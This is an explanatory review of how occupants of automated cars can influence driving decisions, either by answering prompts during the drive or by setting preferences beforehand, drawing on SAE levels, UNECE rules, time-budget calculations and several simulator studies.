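# Reactive and preset control in automated vehicles: asking the occupant during the drive or letting them set preferences beforehand

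## Two ways for an occupant to influence an automated car

An automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on some or all roads. Its occupants, meaning anyone who rides in it, whether or not they could also drive, may still want a say in how it drives. There are two ways to give them one. Reactive control lets the occupant influence a single decision when it arises, usually because the car asks. Preset control lets the occupant choose beforehand how the car should behave, and the car then applies that setting without asking.

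Suppose an automated car has caught up with a slow cyclist on a two-lane country road. The oncoming lane is clear for long enough to pass with a proper gap, but the car could also stay behind for a minute or two until the road widens. Both options are legal and safe, and the sensor data don't settle which is right. The choice depends largely on whether the occupant is late, gets nervous when overtaking, or minds following a cyclist closely, though the cyclist has an interest too. This is an uncertain manoeuvre, meaning that the car has no clear best choice and either has several permissible options or its reading of the scene is uncertain.

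With reactive control, the car asks the occupant, on the screen or over the speakers, whether to overtake or stay behind. The occupant has a few seconds to answer this prompt because the gap in the oncoming traffic will close. The time budget runs from the prompt to the last moment at which the car can still use an answer. If the occupant taps "overtake", the car checks that the gap is still there and goes. If the occupant doesn't answer, for example because they are reading, the car needs a fallback, which here would presumably be to stay behind.

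With preset control, the occupant chooses a driving style beforehand, perhaps weeks earlier. A driving style is the pattern of speeds, gaps, accelerations and lane choices that makes a car feel cautious or assertive. When the car reaches the cyclist, it applies that style, and the occupant may never notice that there was a decision to make. The planning software in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) works similarly. When its driving objective is "aggressive", the car starts to pass earlier, and when it is "conservative", the car keeps a larger following gap and moves more smoothly. The safety constraints are the same for both. That system sets the objective from signs of the passenger's state and purpose, such as a tense posture or a child to collect from school, rather than from a menu, but the planner would use a menu choice in the same way.

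An occupant who is prompted during the drive can see the particular cyclist or bend, but has only seconds to think about it. Setting preferences beforehand allows much more time, but the occupant has to decide about cyclists in general.

### Three layers of driving

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driving task into three layers, and most of the literature still uses this division. The strategic layer covers the destination, the route and the time of arrival. The tactical layer covers when to perform manoeuvres such as turning, changing lanes and overtaking. The operational layer covers the steering, braking and accelerating that carry out each manoeuvre.

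Terken and Pfleging (2020), in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*, examined these layers to find where an occupant would still want influence. They reason that even in a fully automated car, people will choose where to go, although the car may refuse an arrival time that requires speeding, and that hardly anyone will want to work the pedals. The problems arise between these two levels. In one of their cases, two trucks are moving slowly in the right-hand lane shortly before a motorway exit. A human driver may judge that there is room to pass both and still make the exit, but a car that drives defensively would stay behind them. In another, a car waits for several minutes at a busy pedestrian crossing because it never uses the small gaps between pedestrians.

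These cases come from traffic observations and conversations with colleagues and experts, and they rest on the assumption that automated cars will drive defensively and follow the rules. They show why an occupant might intervene but not how often, and some would not arise if the car drove more assertively. Two also involve breaking the speed limit, so they are not choices between permissible options.

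Reactive and preset control both belong mainly to the tactical layer. A driving style also affects the operational layer, since a car on an assertive setting pulls away harder from a traffic light. But the occupant chooses only the manner of driving, while the car controls the throttle.

### Who must watch the road, and who may sleep

What a car can reasonably ask of an occupant depends on what else the occupant may be doing. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 0 to 2, the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even while the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, the human can look away but must drive when the feature requests it. According to a chart from SAE International (2021), Level 4 and 5 features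 "will not require you to take over driving". Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, while Level 5 features work under all conditions.

Once a system performs the whole driving task, the person in the driver's seat is either a user who stands ready to take over, as at Level 3, or a passenger, as at Level 4. A Level 3 user therefore has to stay awake, while a Level 4 passenger may sleep. *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the SAE role table, in which the Level 4 passenger does not have to drive or step in when something fails. The chair of the SAE committee told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there are no levels between Level 3 and Level 4.

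The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role designers intend people to have, regardless of what they actually do, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

A preset works the same way at every level of automation, but a prompt depends on the occupant's attention. If the car is behind a cyclist, a Level 2 prompt reaches someone who should already be watching the road. At Level 3, it may reach someone who is watching a film. At Level 4, there may be no one awake to respond, so a car that relies on prompts needs a fallback that is acceptable every time.

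### Prompts, takeover requests and interventions

A takeover request requires a person to resume steering and braking, whereas a prompt only asks for a choice while the car keeps driving. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, distinguish the two by whether the driving mode changes. A takeover switches the car from automated to manual driving. What they call cooperation keeps the car in the same mode, fits into a short, self-contained window and never involves steering. They want to avoid returning the wheel to people who have stopped attending to the road because they resume control poorly. Even with enough time, such people may respond late or wrongly to a critical incident, and their steering can be unstable afterwards.

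*Towards Cooperative Driving* presents an earlier design, by Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in which the prompt asks more of the occupant than the cyclist prompt does. A car on a country road comes up to a stationary vehicle in its lane. Its sensors detect only a non-moving object, while a human can see at a glance whether this is an accident, a breakdown or bad parking. The car therefore offers two options, to stop behind the vehicle or to pass it, and continues driving itself once the person has chosen. The person supplies information that the car lacks, and may also have to judge whether passing is safe where a hill hides the oncoming traffic. If the person doesn't answer, the car asks them to take over and, as a last resort, stops, so one episode can include both a request to choose and a request to take over.

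Figures for the time available to the driver need care because studies use terms inconsistently. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. One much-cited 2013 paper uses "take-over time" to mean how much warning a driver gets before the critical event, while the later ISO standard uses it to mean the time the driver takes to react.

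Reactive control can also start with the occupant. In a user-initiated intervention, the occupant instructs the car without being asked, for example by telling it to go after seeing that the road past the cyclist is clear. Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019), in *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, give the example of telling a car to stop at the next parking lot. The interface in *Strong Together* (2020) is a borderline case, because the occupant started the exchange but in one version the car then asked a question. Participants in a simulated car first pressed a button to intervene. In one version they then chose "Go" or "Stop", and in the other the car asked, for instance, whether the person at a crosswalk really wanted to cross. Participants were already watching the road and wanted something when they pressed the button, so the results are a poor guide to how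 occupants would respond to a question that interrupts a film they are watching. The car remained responsible for safety throughout and would not turn into a gap that was too small.

The same distinction exists in law. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for approving Level 2 systems and separates three kinds of manoeuvre:

- driver-initiated, where the driver commands the manoeuvre without a prior request from the system;
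- driver-confirmed, where the system proposes it with at least a visual signal and leaves sufficient time to confirm;
- system-initiated, where the system acts after giving the driver sufficient notice to react.

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre does not happen without confirmation, so the car would stay behind the cyclist if the driver did not respond. UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane, so under these rules the driver must confirm overtaking but not waiting. The driver stays responsible in all three cases. A UNECE working party has already adopted draft amendments to these rules that extend system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-off driving, though Norway's representative warned that they may bring such systems too close to automated driving.

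### Preference, perceived agency, comfort and trust

Experiments on the two models mostly measure one or more of four things. One of these is preference, or which version people would choose. Researchers measure it by letting participants try several versions and rank them, or by having them pick a setting.

Perceived agency is the feeling of causing what the car does. Researchers usually measure it with a rating after the drive. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which compares manual steering with two ways of dividing it between human and car, has participants rate the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. *Strong Together* addresses the same feeling with a questionnaire on psychological needs, including autonomy and competence. Perceived agency differs from locus of control, a personality trait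 also discussed in this literature, which is how far people believe in general that what happens on the road depends on them.

Comfort is how physically and mentally at ease the ride makes someone feel. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) lists tools for measuring it, including a ten-point ride-comfort scale, a handset on which passengers report discomfort continuously, and sensors for heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size. Trust is the willingness to rely on the car, and a common questionnaire measures it with twelve items, five of which are about distrust. A high score is not good in itself, because trust should match how reliable the car is. Researchers call this calibrated trust, and they cannot establish it from a questionnaire without a record of how reliable the car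 was.

Asking the occupant during the drive can make them feel more in control but less relaxed. For example, an occupant may have to look up from a book, judge the gap beside a cyclist and tap "overtake" with three seconds left. This lets them influence the car, but it interrupts their reading and leaves them worried that they chose badly. Preset control can have the opposite effect, giving a smooth ride in which the occupant feels like a passive passenger. Which version they prefer depends on whether they care more about feeling in control or being relaxed. A study that reports only trust, or only preference, therefore misses much of the difference between the two. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026), with 33 participants, reports agency, trust, perceived danger and agreement with the car's handoff decisions separately.

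Even two measures of the same outcome can give different results. Bhide and colleagues describe an experiment in which passengers rode in a car that only appeared to be automated. The passengers reported more discomfort when the car drove assertively than when it drove defensively, but their heart rates did not differ significantly. Ratings have weaknesses, since some people agree with almost any statement and others give the answer they think is respectable. But heart rate responds to many things besides discomfort, so the passengers' own reports deserve more weight when the question is how a ride felt.

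### Simulators, virtual reality and hidden humans

Some studies involve no driving. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), workshop participants looked at computer-generated scenes on a flipchart, imagined themselves in the driver's seat, and worked out how much autonomy the car should have and what its interface should look like. This method brings out wishes that a fixed questionnaire would miss, but it cannot show how people would behave, and ratings of cars that nobody has ridden in are a known source of bias.

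A driving simulator puts the participant in a seat in front of a simulated road. The one in *Towards Cooperative Driving* had three 40-inch screens, a gaming wheel and pedals, and a tablet that played videos until the car asked a question. A simulator can give every participant the same obstacle at the same distance, time each answer to a fraction of a second, and let people safely make mistakes that would be dangerous on a real road. But a fixed seat produces none of the braking and swaying that make a real ride uncomfortable, and participants know that a cyclist on the screen cannot get hurt. In virtual reality, a headset replaces the screens, so participants can look around a cabin with no steering wheel or watch a cyclist pass the side window. This suits research on passengers, but it still lacks real motion and danger.

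In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the automation. This person may perform only one function, as in the same simulator, where participants answered some prompts aloud and the experimenter secretly did the speech recognition. A concealed driver can also do all the driving on a real road, which gives passengers real motion and traffic and lets researchers test an interface before the technology behind it exists. However, no human drives exactly the same way twice, and a competent hidden driver does not make a machine's mistakes, so the method is poorly suited to studying how trust responds to those mistakes.

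Tests with actual automated vehicles are the most realistic and the hardest to arrange. *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* reports a test from the cyclist's side. On a controlled course, a vehicle came up behind each of 29 cyclists and either followed or overtook them, sometimes under automation and sometimes under manual control. Parkin, of the University of the West of England, reports a trial that ran the same manoeuvres on a road and in a simulator with 134 people. This is a direct way to check whether simulator results carry over to the road, but only the drivers had the same viewpoint in both. The cyclists and pedestrians watched from the footway in the road trial and sat inside the car in the simulator.

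Short sessions also limit what a study can show. A session in *Towards Cooperative Driving* took 60 to 75 minutes, and each person encountered a broken-down car twelve times. A session of that length can show whether people understand a prompt and answer it in time. It would take a longer study to find out whether they would tire of prompts over a year of commuting, or would ever go back and change a setting they disliked.

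## How a prompt during the drive works

Before an automated car asks its occupant about the cyclist, it has to detect that it has no clear best choice and work out whether the occupant could help. It then picks the options to offer, asks and waits. The car checks any answer against its safety limits before acting, and uses its fallback if no answer comes.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about wishes

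A car can be uncertain about what is happening on the road or about what its occupant wants. It may be unable to tell whether a pedestrian at the kerb means to cross, which doesn't depend on the occupant's preferences. Behind a cyclist, it may have all the measurements it needs but still no basis for choosing between overtaking and waiting, because the choice depends on whether the occupant is in a hurry. The design by Walch and colleagues uses prompts for both kinds of uncertainty. The car can ask about an obstacle in the lane that it can't identify, or ask whether the occupant will put up with a bumpy road to take a shortcut.

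An occupant can supply facts about the scene only if they see it well. From the back seat, at night or with a van blocking the view, they may see less than the car's sensors detect. They know their own wishes best, though they may have to look at the road to know how they feel about a particular overtake.

A prompt can leave it unclear whether the car is asking about the occupant's preferences or about the road. If the car asks "Overtake?" to find out whether the occupant is in a hurry, the occupant may think the question is whether the road is clear, and say no because they can't see round the bend. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The occupant says yes, assuming the car has checked the road, and the car treats the yes as evidence that the road is clear.

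*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robotics paper, handles the two kinds of doubt separately. If a person's command is ambiguous, the robot can ask which target they meant, since a different destination changes the whole plan. If it can't fully observe the obstacles, it plans a path beforehand for each possible arrangement. A car could likewise prepare one plan in case the pedestrian steps out and another in case they don't.

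### Detecting the doubt and picking the options

To detect doubt about facts, the car needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) uses the likelihood that the car assigns to a pedestrian crossing. The car handles the pedestrian alone if that likelihood is clearly high or clearly low, and asks the person only about the cases in between. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the car ask remote human helpers, rather than occupants, when it enters a region of high uncertainty or when the probability of a collision is rising.

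Uncertainty about what the occupant wants would show up as two manoeuvres that the car rates about equally. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, describe a car that lists every possible manoeuvre, weighs their advantages and drawbacks, and suggests the one with the best score. They use the scores to make suggestions, but a near-tie between following and overtaking would also be a natural time to prompt the occupant.

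If the car misjudges a situation with high confidence, it doesn't ask the occupant, so nothing signals the failure. If the detection threshold is too sensitive, the car asks unnecessarily, for example about every parked van. The experiments provide little evidence about either failure, because Kuribayashi and colleagues decided in advance which pedestrians would count as ambiguous, and Walch and colleagues assumed that the car could recognise its own limits.

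Once the car detects that it is uncertain, it has to decide whether to involve a person. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, notes that a question takes attention and time while the car keeps moving. Sometimes the car can get the information without asking. The controller in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) predicts how the car's own movements will reduce its uncertainty about another road user, and stops probing as further information becomes less valuable. For instance, a car might slow slightly to see whether the pedestrian starts to walk.

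The alternative to asking occupants what they want is to infer it from their behaviour, as the system in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* does. One of its example profiles pairs fidgeting, repeated glances at a watch and anxious looks at the traffic with an "aggressive" driving objective. But a passenger frightened by the traffic might behave in much the same way and want the car to slow down, which the system could find out by asking.

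If the car does ask, it needs a short list of legal and feasible manoeuvres. In the design by Walch and colleagues, a car that finds no suitable option skips the question and requests a takeover. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues note in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (2021) that the manoeuvres on offer may not match a person's real reason for wanting to intervene. For example, an occupant who thinks a cyclist is about to turn left can't say so if the only buttons are "overtake" and "stay behind".

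The car may also offer an option that it shouldn't. Walch and colleagues included 128 trials in which every manoeuvre on offer broke traffic rules. Participants accepted a manoeuvre in 19 of them, sometimes because they had misread a road sign. The car therefore has to remove bad options before it asks, because it can't rely on the occupant to spot them.

### Choosing, approving and vetoing

The wording of a prompt determines how much of the decision the car has already made. The usual way to describe this is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. At level 1 the human gets no help from the computer, and at level 10 the computer decides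 everything and ignores the human. These numbers have nothing to do with the SAE levels. The three common forms of prompt sit near the middle of the scale:

| Form of prompt | Example | Level on the ten-level scale | If the occupant says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from options | "Overtake or stay behind?" | 3: the computer narrows the choice to a few options | The car needs a separate fallback |
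| Approve a proposal | "Shall I overtake?" | 5: the computer acts on its suggestion if the human approves | The car stays behind |
| Veto within a time limit | "Overtaking in five seconds. Cancel?" | 6: the computer acts unless the human objects in time | The car overtakes |

Approval and veto prompts can involve the same manoeuvre and the same button, but they differ in what the car does if the occupant doesn't respond. If the occupant is asleep, a car that needs approval to overtake a cyclist stays behind, while one that only allows a veto pulls out. The driver-confirmed manoeuvres in the UNECE rules for Level 2 systems require approval. A veto demands less of the occupant, who can ignore every prompt they agree with, but the car can't distinguish agreement from a missed prompt.

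A veto is much less worrying when the car defaults to the cautious option. Kuribayashi and colleagues have the car assume that an ambiguous pedestrian will cross, so it brakes unless the occupant corrects it. They chose this arrangement because people are poor at continuous monitoring and at noticing hazards that a machine has missed, but find it easier to dismiss a false alarm. If the occupant misses a prompt about a pedestrian who is only looking at a phone, the car slows down unnecessarily.

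The ten levels describe how a decision gets made, but not every prompt asks for a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A question about the pedestrian's intention involves the occupant in the analysis, while the car still decides what to do. A question about overtaking involves them in the decision.

Asking also takes time. In the simulator of Walch and colleagues, the car spent four seconds showing and speaking a warning about an unidentified obstacle before it presented the options. The warning explained why a question was coming. An occupant who misses or misunderstands it may answer a different question from the one the car asked.

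### How many seconds the occupant has

The time available is the distance to the decision point divided by the car's speed. Suppose the car is following the cyclist at 20 km/h, about 5.6 metres per second, and the last place where it can start to overtake before a bend is 50 metres ahead. It will get there in 9 seconds. If the car needs half a second to recheck the road before pulling out, the time budget is 8.5 seconds. The occupant might spend it like this:

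- 0.5 seconds to notice the prompt and look up;
- 2.5 seconds to look at the road and mirrors;
- 2 seconds to decide;
- 1 second to press the button.

The total is 6 seconds, which leaves 2.5 to spare. The distance, the speed and the times for rechecking, deciding and pressing are illustrative. The first two items on the list come from an earlier takeover experiment summarised in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). On average, people looked away from their other task 0.5 seconds after a takeover request and had scanned the mirrors after about 3 seconds.

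However, understanding the situation on the road takes longer than looking at the road. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. If those 7 seconds replace the first 3 seconds, the occupant needs 10 seconds and answers 1.5 seconds too late.

Some judgements take longer still. In the 2017 experiment, 34 people watched clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then reconstructed where the surrounding cars were and how fast they were going. Their placement of the cars stopped improving with clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Reconstructing a whole scene from memory is harder than judging one gap, so a prompt probably requires less time. But whether there is room to overtake depends heavily on the speed of any oncoming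 car, and people were slow to judge speed, so it makes more sense for the car to measure the gap and ask only whether the occupant wants to use it.

Drivers also find it hard to spot hidden hazards quickly. In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning before a hazard that might be concealed. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a concealed pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving themselves.

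Response times also vary widely around the average, depending on the person and the situation. The trade publication EE World reports that in a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Taking the wheel is more work than tapping a screen, but if a designer bases a prompt's time limit on the average response, many slower occupants will still miss it.

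The car can gain time by asking earlier or slowing down. The prompt sequence of Walch and colleagues began 200 metres before the obstacle, which the car would reach in 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Slowing to 40 km/h extended this to 18 seconds. The extra time was necessary because the warning took 4 seconds and people took another 10 to 11 on average to answer. Slowing down works for a stationary obstacle, but it helps less with the cyclist, because oncoming traffic closes the gap even if the car slows.

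Asking earlier also has a drawback, at least for questions of fact. Kuribayashi and colleagues gave people 6 seconds to answer before the car began to brake, 50 metres from the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the prompt starts more than 130 metres away. A person who answers at once has to judge the pedestrian's intentions from that distance, but waiting for a better view may mean answering after the car has begun to brake.

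### Waiting for the answer and checking it

The car has to keep driving safely while it waits for an answer. Behind the cyclist, it must hold a proper gap and stay where both options remain possible. Feng argues that the car's plan must cover ambiguous answers and silence as well as clear answers, and that its safety limits must hold throughout the exchange. Feng also warns against reading too much into a reply. A driver who says "I'm ready" before a takeover may simply be complying. Similarly, an occupant might tap "overtake" just to get the film back.

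A sensible answer can also go out of date. Xie and colleagues list questions whose right answer changes with delay, including whether to overtake a cyclist before the lane narrows, which goes from yes to no. They express the problem as a probability. If the car asks at time *t* and carries out manoeuvre *a* after a delay *τ*, the safety of the answer is

*S*(*a*, *τ*) = the probability that the car and any obstacle do not overlap at time *t* + *τ*.

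The manoeuvre passes if *S*(*a*, *τ*) is greater than 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the collision probability the designer will tolerate. The delay is nearly all human response time when the car asks an occupant, but with a remote helper it also includes the time the question and answer spend on the network. The car has to evaluate the manoeuvre using where everyone will be when it starts, because the scene will have changed since the car asked the question.

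Xie and colleagues tested the effect of delay in simulated traffic conflicts. In right turns with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car collided in 80.8% of runs when the simulated helper ignored the delay and in 9.0% when the helper took it into account. At 0.4 seconds, the figures were 97.3% and 72.8%. These figures are a poor guide to real crash rates, because the conflicts were staged, the helper was a software rule, and the rule tolerated a collision probability of 0.3, far too high for a real road. But they show that an answer can become outdated within tenths of a second, and occupants take seconds to respond.

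The car should treat an occupant's answer as a request that it can refuse. In the design by Xie and colleagues, the planning software rejects any command that is outdated or physically impossible before it reaches the steering and brakes. If the car rejects an occupant's answer, it should presumably tell them, or the button will seem broken.

How much this check has to catch depends on what an answer can change. Wang and colleagues let a driver look at a truck on a merging lane and press a button to warn that it may cut in. The car then sets the probability of the truck changing lanes to 1 and decides whether to slow down or move over. A mistaken warning may cause an unnecessary manoeuvre, but the planner still has to find a safe one. In the design by Kuribayashi and colleagues, the person's answer can remove a hazard from the car's plan, so a mistake can send the car towards someone who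 is about to step out. They intended close-range emergency braking to catch such mistakes but did not include it in their experiment, where the person's answer always prevailed.

If the occupant's answer passes the check, the car carries out the manoeuvre and keeps checking. If an oncoming vehicle appears after the car has pulled out, the car must be able to brake and drop back behind the cyclist, even though the occupant asked it to overtake.

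### When no answer comes

In the design by Walch and colleagues, if the occupant doesn't answer a prompt, the car issues a takeover request and then stops. This suits a Level 3 car. If the passenger in a Level 4 car is asleep, the car could only stop, and stopping on a country road because nobody answered a question about a cyclist would create a new danger.

A question about the occupant's wishes is easier to resolve, because the car has already found every option on the list to be safe. It can choose the one the occupant is least likely to object to, which here is probably to stay behind. For a question of fact, the car can assume the more dangerous answer, as it does when it brakes for the ambiguous pedestrian. Both fallbacks slow the car down, and using them often may annoy the drivers behind it.

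### Earlier designs in which people command manoeuvres

Letting the person choose the manoeuvre while the car does the steering is an older idea than these prompts. In Conduct-by-Wire, a German research project, drivers gave commands such as "change lane" instead of turning the wheel, and the car carried them out. H-Mode took its name from the relationship between a rider and a horse. In the version that Baltzer and colleagues describe, the driver holds a stick that senses how tightly they grip it. The driver does most of the steering when gripping it tightly. When holding it loosely, they can nudge it to the left to request a lane change, and the car displays the path it has chosen so that they can correct a misunderstanding. If the driver lets go on a suitable road, the car chooses the manoeuvres itself.

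Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried this in a simulator and found the loose-grip mode the most comfortable, rating its division of control 6.1 out of 7 on average. They said it felt safer than steering and that they enjoyed being more involved than when the car did everything. But they were there to operate the system and had no other activity, such as reading or watching a film, to return to.

Walch and colleagues kept the manoeuvre commands but limited them to moments when the car is uncertain, so that the occupant can do something else in between. Kuribayashi and colleagues object that even an occasional command requires the person to take in all the surrounding risks quickly and accurately. Their own prompt concerns a single pedestrian, so someone who has just looked up from a game can answer it more easily.

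## What experiments on prompts found

Researchers have mostly proposed prompts as a way to spare people from taking the wheel, so their experiments usually compare answering a prompt with steering. Only two of the experiments below compare letting the occupant influence decisions with a car that decides everything itself, which is the alternative an occupant reading a book would consider. All the experiments took place in driving simulators, at a desktop screen or in virtual reality.

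### Choosing a manoeuvre or taking the wheel

Walch and colleagues tested 32 people in 2016, mostly students, whose average age was 25. Participants were watching film trailers when the car approached the broken-down vehicle in its lane, just beyond a right turn. In one version, the car asked whether it should turn right before the obstacle, and answering "no" meant taking over. In the other, participants could also tell it to pass the obstacle on the left. To make sure that people watched the trailers, the researchers quizzed them afterwards. They promised a €10 voucher to each of the two people who did best on the quiz, speed of answering and obeying traffic rules.

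Participants accepted a suggestion in 238 of the 256 trials (93%) in which the car's suggestions were legal. At the end, 26 of the 32 participants said they preferred letting the car carry out a suggestion to handling the situation themselves. On seven-point scales, participants rated the exchange as easy (6.4 on average) and not stressful (2.0). Fourteen said they had weighed up the situation and the suggestions before choosing, though some of the group also accepted the illegal manoeuvres mentioned earlier.

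Participants in this experiment clearly preferred choosing what the car should do to steering it themselves. It is harder to tell whether they liked being asked, because the car never dealt with the obstacle on its own. Accepting a suggestion was the quickest way to get back to the trailers, and eight participants gave convenience as their reason.

The response times also raise some doubt about how closely people studied the road. In half the trials, the researchers made the scene busier by adding a police car and another vehicle at the roadside, but participants took no longer to answer. They did take about half a second longer with three options than with two, and one man took over whenever he saw three because there was too much to read.

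Preference went the other way in a motorway experiment. Muslim, Liang and Itoh (2020), in *Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of Sharing Decision and Control in Automated Driving*, had drivers in a simulator avoid slow traffic in four ways:

- the driver could take the wheel and avoid it without any help from the car;
- the car asked the driver to take over and avoid it;
- the car avoided it by itself if the driver approved;
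- the car avoided it by itself without asking.

Drivers preferred the two versions in which they did the steering, but the version that asked for their approval produced better usability, engagement and driving performance than the others. The manoeuvre may explain some of the difference from the 2016 result, since most drivers are more used to getting past slow traffic on a motorway than an unidentified obstacle on a country road.

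### Stepping in without a prompt

*Strong Together*, an anonymised 2020 manuscript, tested user-initiated intervention rather than prompts. The final version appears to be *The Joy of Collaborating with Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wiegand, Holländer and colleagues, 2020), which has the same number of participants and the same two interface concepts. The figures below come from the manuscript.

The 24 participants were between 18 and 63 years old, with a median age of 27. Each experienced two situations in which automated cars tend to hesitate, with four versions of each. In one situation, a pedestrian stood at a crosswalk but did not intend to cross. In the other, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic.

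With full automation, participants could only wait. In the takeover version, they could push a lever on the steering wheel to drive manually. The manuscript calls this version "take-over request", but the car never asked them to take over. The other two versions used a touchscreen. One had the Go and Stop buttons, and the other had the dialogue, which also let participants pick a gap in the traffic from a colour-coded display.

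| Version | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Felt autonomy (higher is more) | Attention demanded (higher is more) | Time for both situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 3.13 | 1.65 | 12 | 185 seconds |
| Takeover | 2.08 | 4.28 | 57 | 140 seconds |
| Go/Stop | 2.04 | 3.76 | 44 | 139 seconds |
| Dialogue | 2.25 | 3.85 | 42 | 152 seconds |

Full automation came last by a wide margin, and the other three versions were too close to rank with 24 participants. Participants felt most autonomous when they could drive, and significantly less autonomous with either touchscreen version. They felt about equally competent in all three versions that let them intervene, and much less competent with full automation.

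Participants complained in thirteen comments that full automation was slow, and in six more that it lacked interaction. But it also drew the most remarks about comfort and relaxation, including one from a participant who was glad to have no decision to make. In six comments on Go/Stop, participants asked for more control. Participants were divided on the dialogue; one liked it because "it feels like the system perceives me", while another called it "complicated and unnecessary, there is too much text". At the crosswalk, the dialogue took 24 seconds on average, compared with 13 for Go/Stop.

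Full automation ranked poorly partly because of how the car behaved. It waited at the crosswalk for 30 seconds for someone who was not going to cross, and participants had been told to arrive as soon as they comfortably could. A car that drove on after five seconds might have ranked much higher. The ranking therefore supports giving people a way to get an overcautious car moving, but it is weak evidence that they want a say when the car is driving well.

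The attention scores also need careful interpretation, because participants had to keep watching for a moment to step in, and a few complained about this. If the car prompted them, they would not need to keep watch, but the prompts would interrupt them.

### How much of the task people want back

*Bridging system limits with human–machine‑cooperation* (Brand, Baumann and Schmitz, 2024, in *Cognition, Technology & Work*) compared four options for how much the occupant should do when an automated car requests help. The study tested 36 people in a simulator built around a real car. Their average age was 45, and all had at least two hours' experience of simulated automated driving.

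The participants rode through a city in a Level 4 car while playing games on a tablet. Five times in each 15-minute drive, the car stopped because it could not interpret another person's behaviour, and prompted the occupant. A pedestrian at a crossing waved it on, for instance, or a cyclist with right of way stopped to look at her phone. There was no time limit. In each of four drives, the occupant had a different way of getting the car past the problem:

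| What the occupant did | Ease of operating it (median, 0–15) | Mental demand (mean, 0–15) | People who ranked it first | People who ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped a button once | 14 | 6.2 | 11 | 10 |
| Held a button down while the car drove at 15 km/h | 14 | 6.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Set the speed with a lever, up to 30 km/h | 12.5 | 7.1 | 7 | 9 |
| Drove manually | 11 | 8.1 | 8 | 13 |

Participants were more comfortable the less they had to do. They found manual driving more disruptive than the other three methods, partly because they had to put the tablet down. But the differences were modest, and they rated all four methods similarly high for safety and trust.

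The single tap was the most common first choice, but also the second most common last choice. It takes the least effort, but eight people objected that it gave them no control once the car had set off. Holding a button down had the best average rank, about 2.1 against 2.5 for the single tap. It requires no steering, and the occupant can stop the car by letting go. Five people liked that it kept their attention on the traffic.

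Brand and colleagues then asked which method people would want in each scene. Most kept their overall favourite. For example, 20 of the 36 participants kept it for the pedestrian scene, and 28 for a junction where a bus was stuck. Those who switched in the pedestrian scene mostly chose methods that had them do less. In the other four scenes, they mostly chose methods that had them do more, because another vehicle might do something unexpected or something might be hidden from view. When explaining why they would drive manually in a particular scene, participants mentioned 27 times that it felt unsafe.

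This is a stronger sign of what people want than the safety ratings, which had little chance to differ because nothing dangerous happened in any drive. But it comes from a situation in which the car was stationary and the occupant could look around for as long as they liked. An occupant who wanted more control behind a cyclist, with the gap in the oncoming traffic about to close, would have to take over quickly. Participants also couldn't leave the car to resolve the situation without them, and Brand and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent requests might change how willing people are to help.

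### Seeing enough of the road to answer

An occupant can judge whether to overtake only if they can see past the vehicle in front. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), a simulated Level 4 car caught up with a slow van on a country road and offered to overtake, leaving the occupant to check for oncoming traffic. Before answering, the occupant could shift the car sideways within its lane to see past the van, as human drivers often do. The researchers call this a "sneak peek". If the occupant ignored the offer, the car stayed behind until the van turned off at the next junction.

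The 27 participants, whose average age was 25, each met the van 18 times. In half the encounters, they moved the car with a slider on a touchscreen and approved the overtake with a button. In the other half, they turned the steering wheel a little to look, and used the indicator to approve. They used the sneak peek in 83% of encounters. It was most popular when the van was in the centre or on the left of the lane, where it hid more of the road. All participants found the sneak peek helpful.

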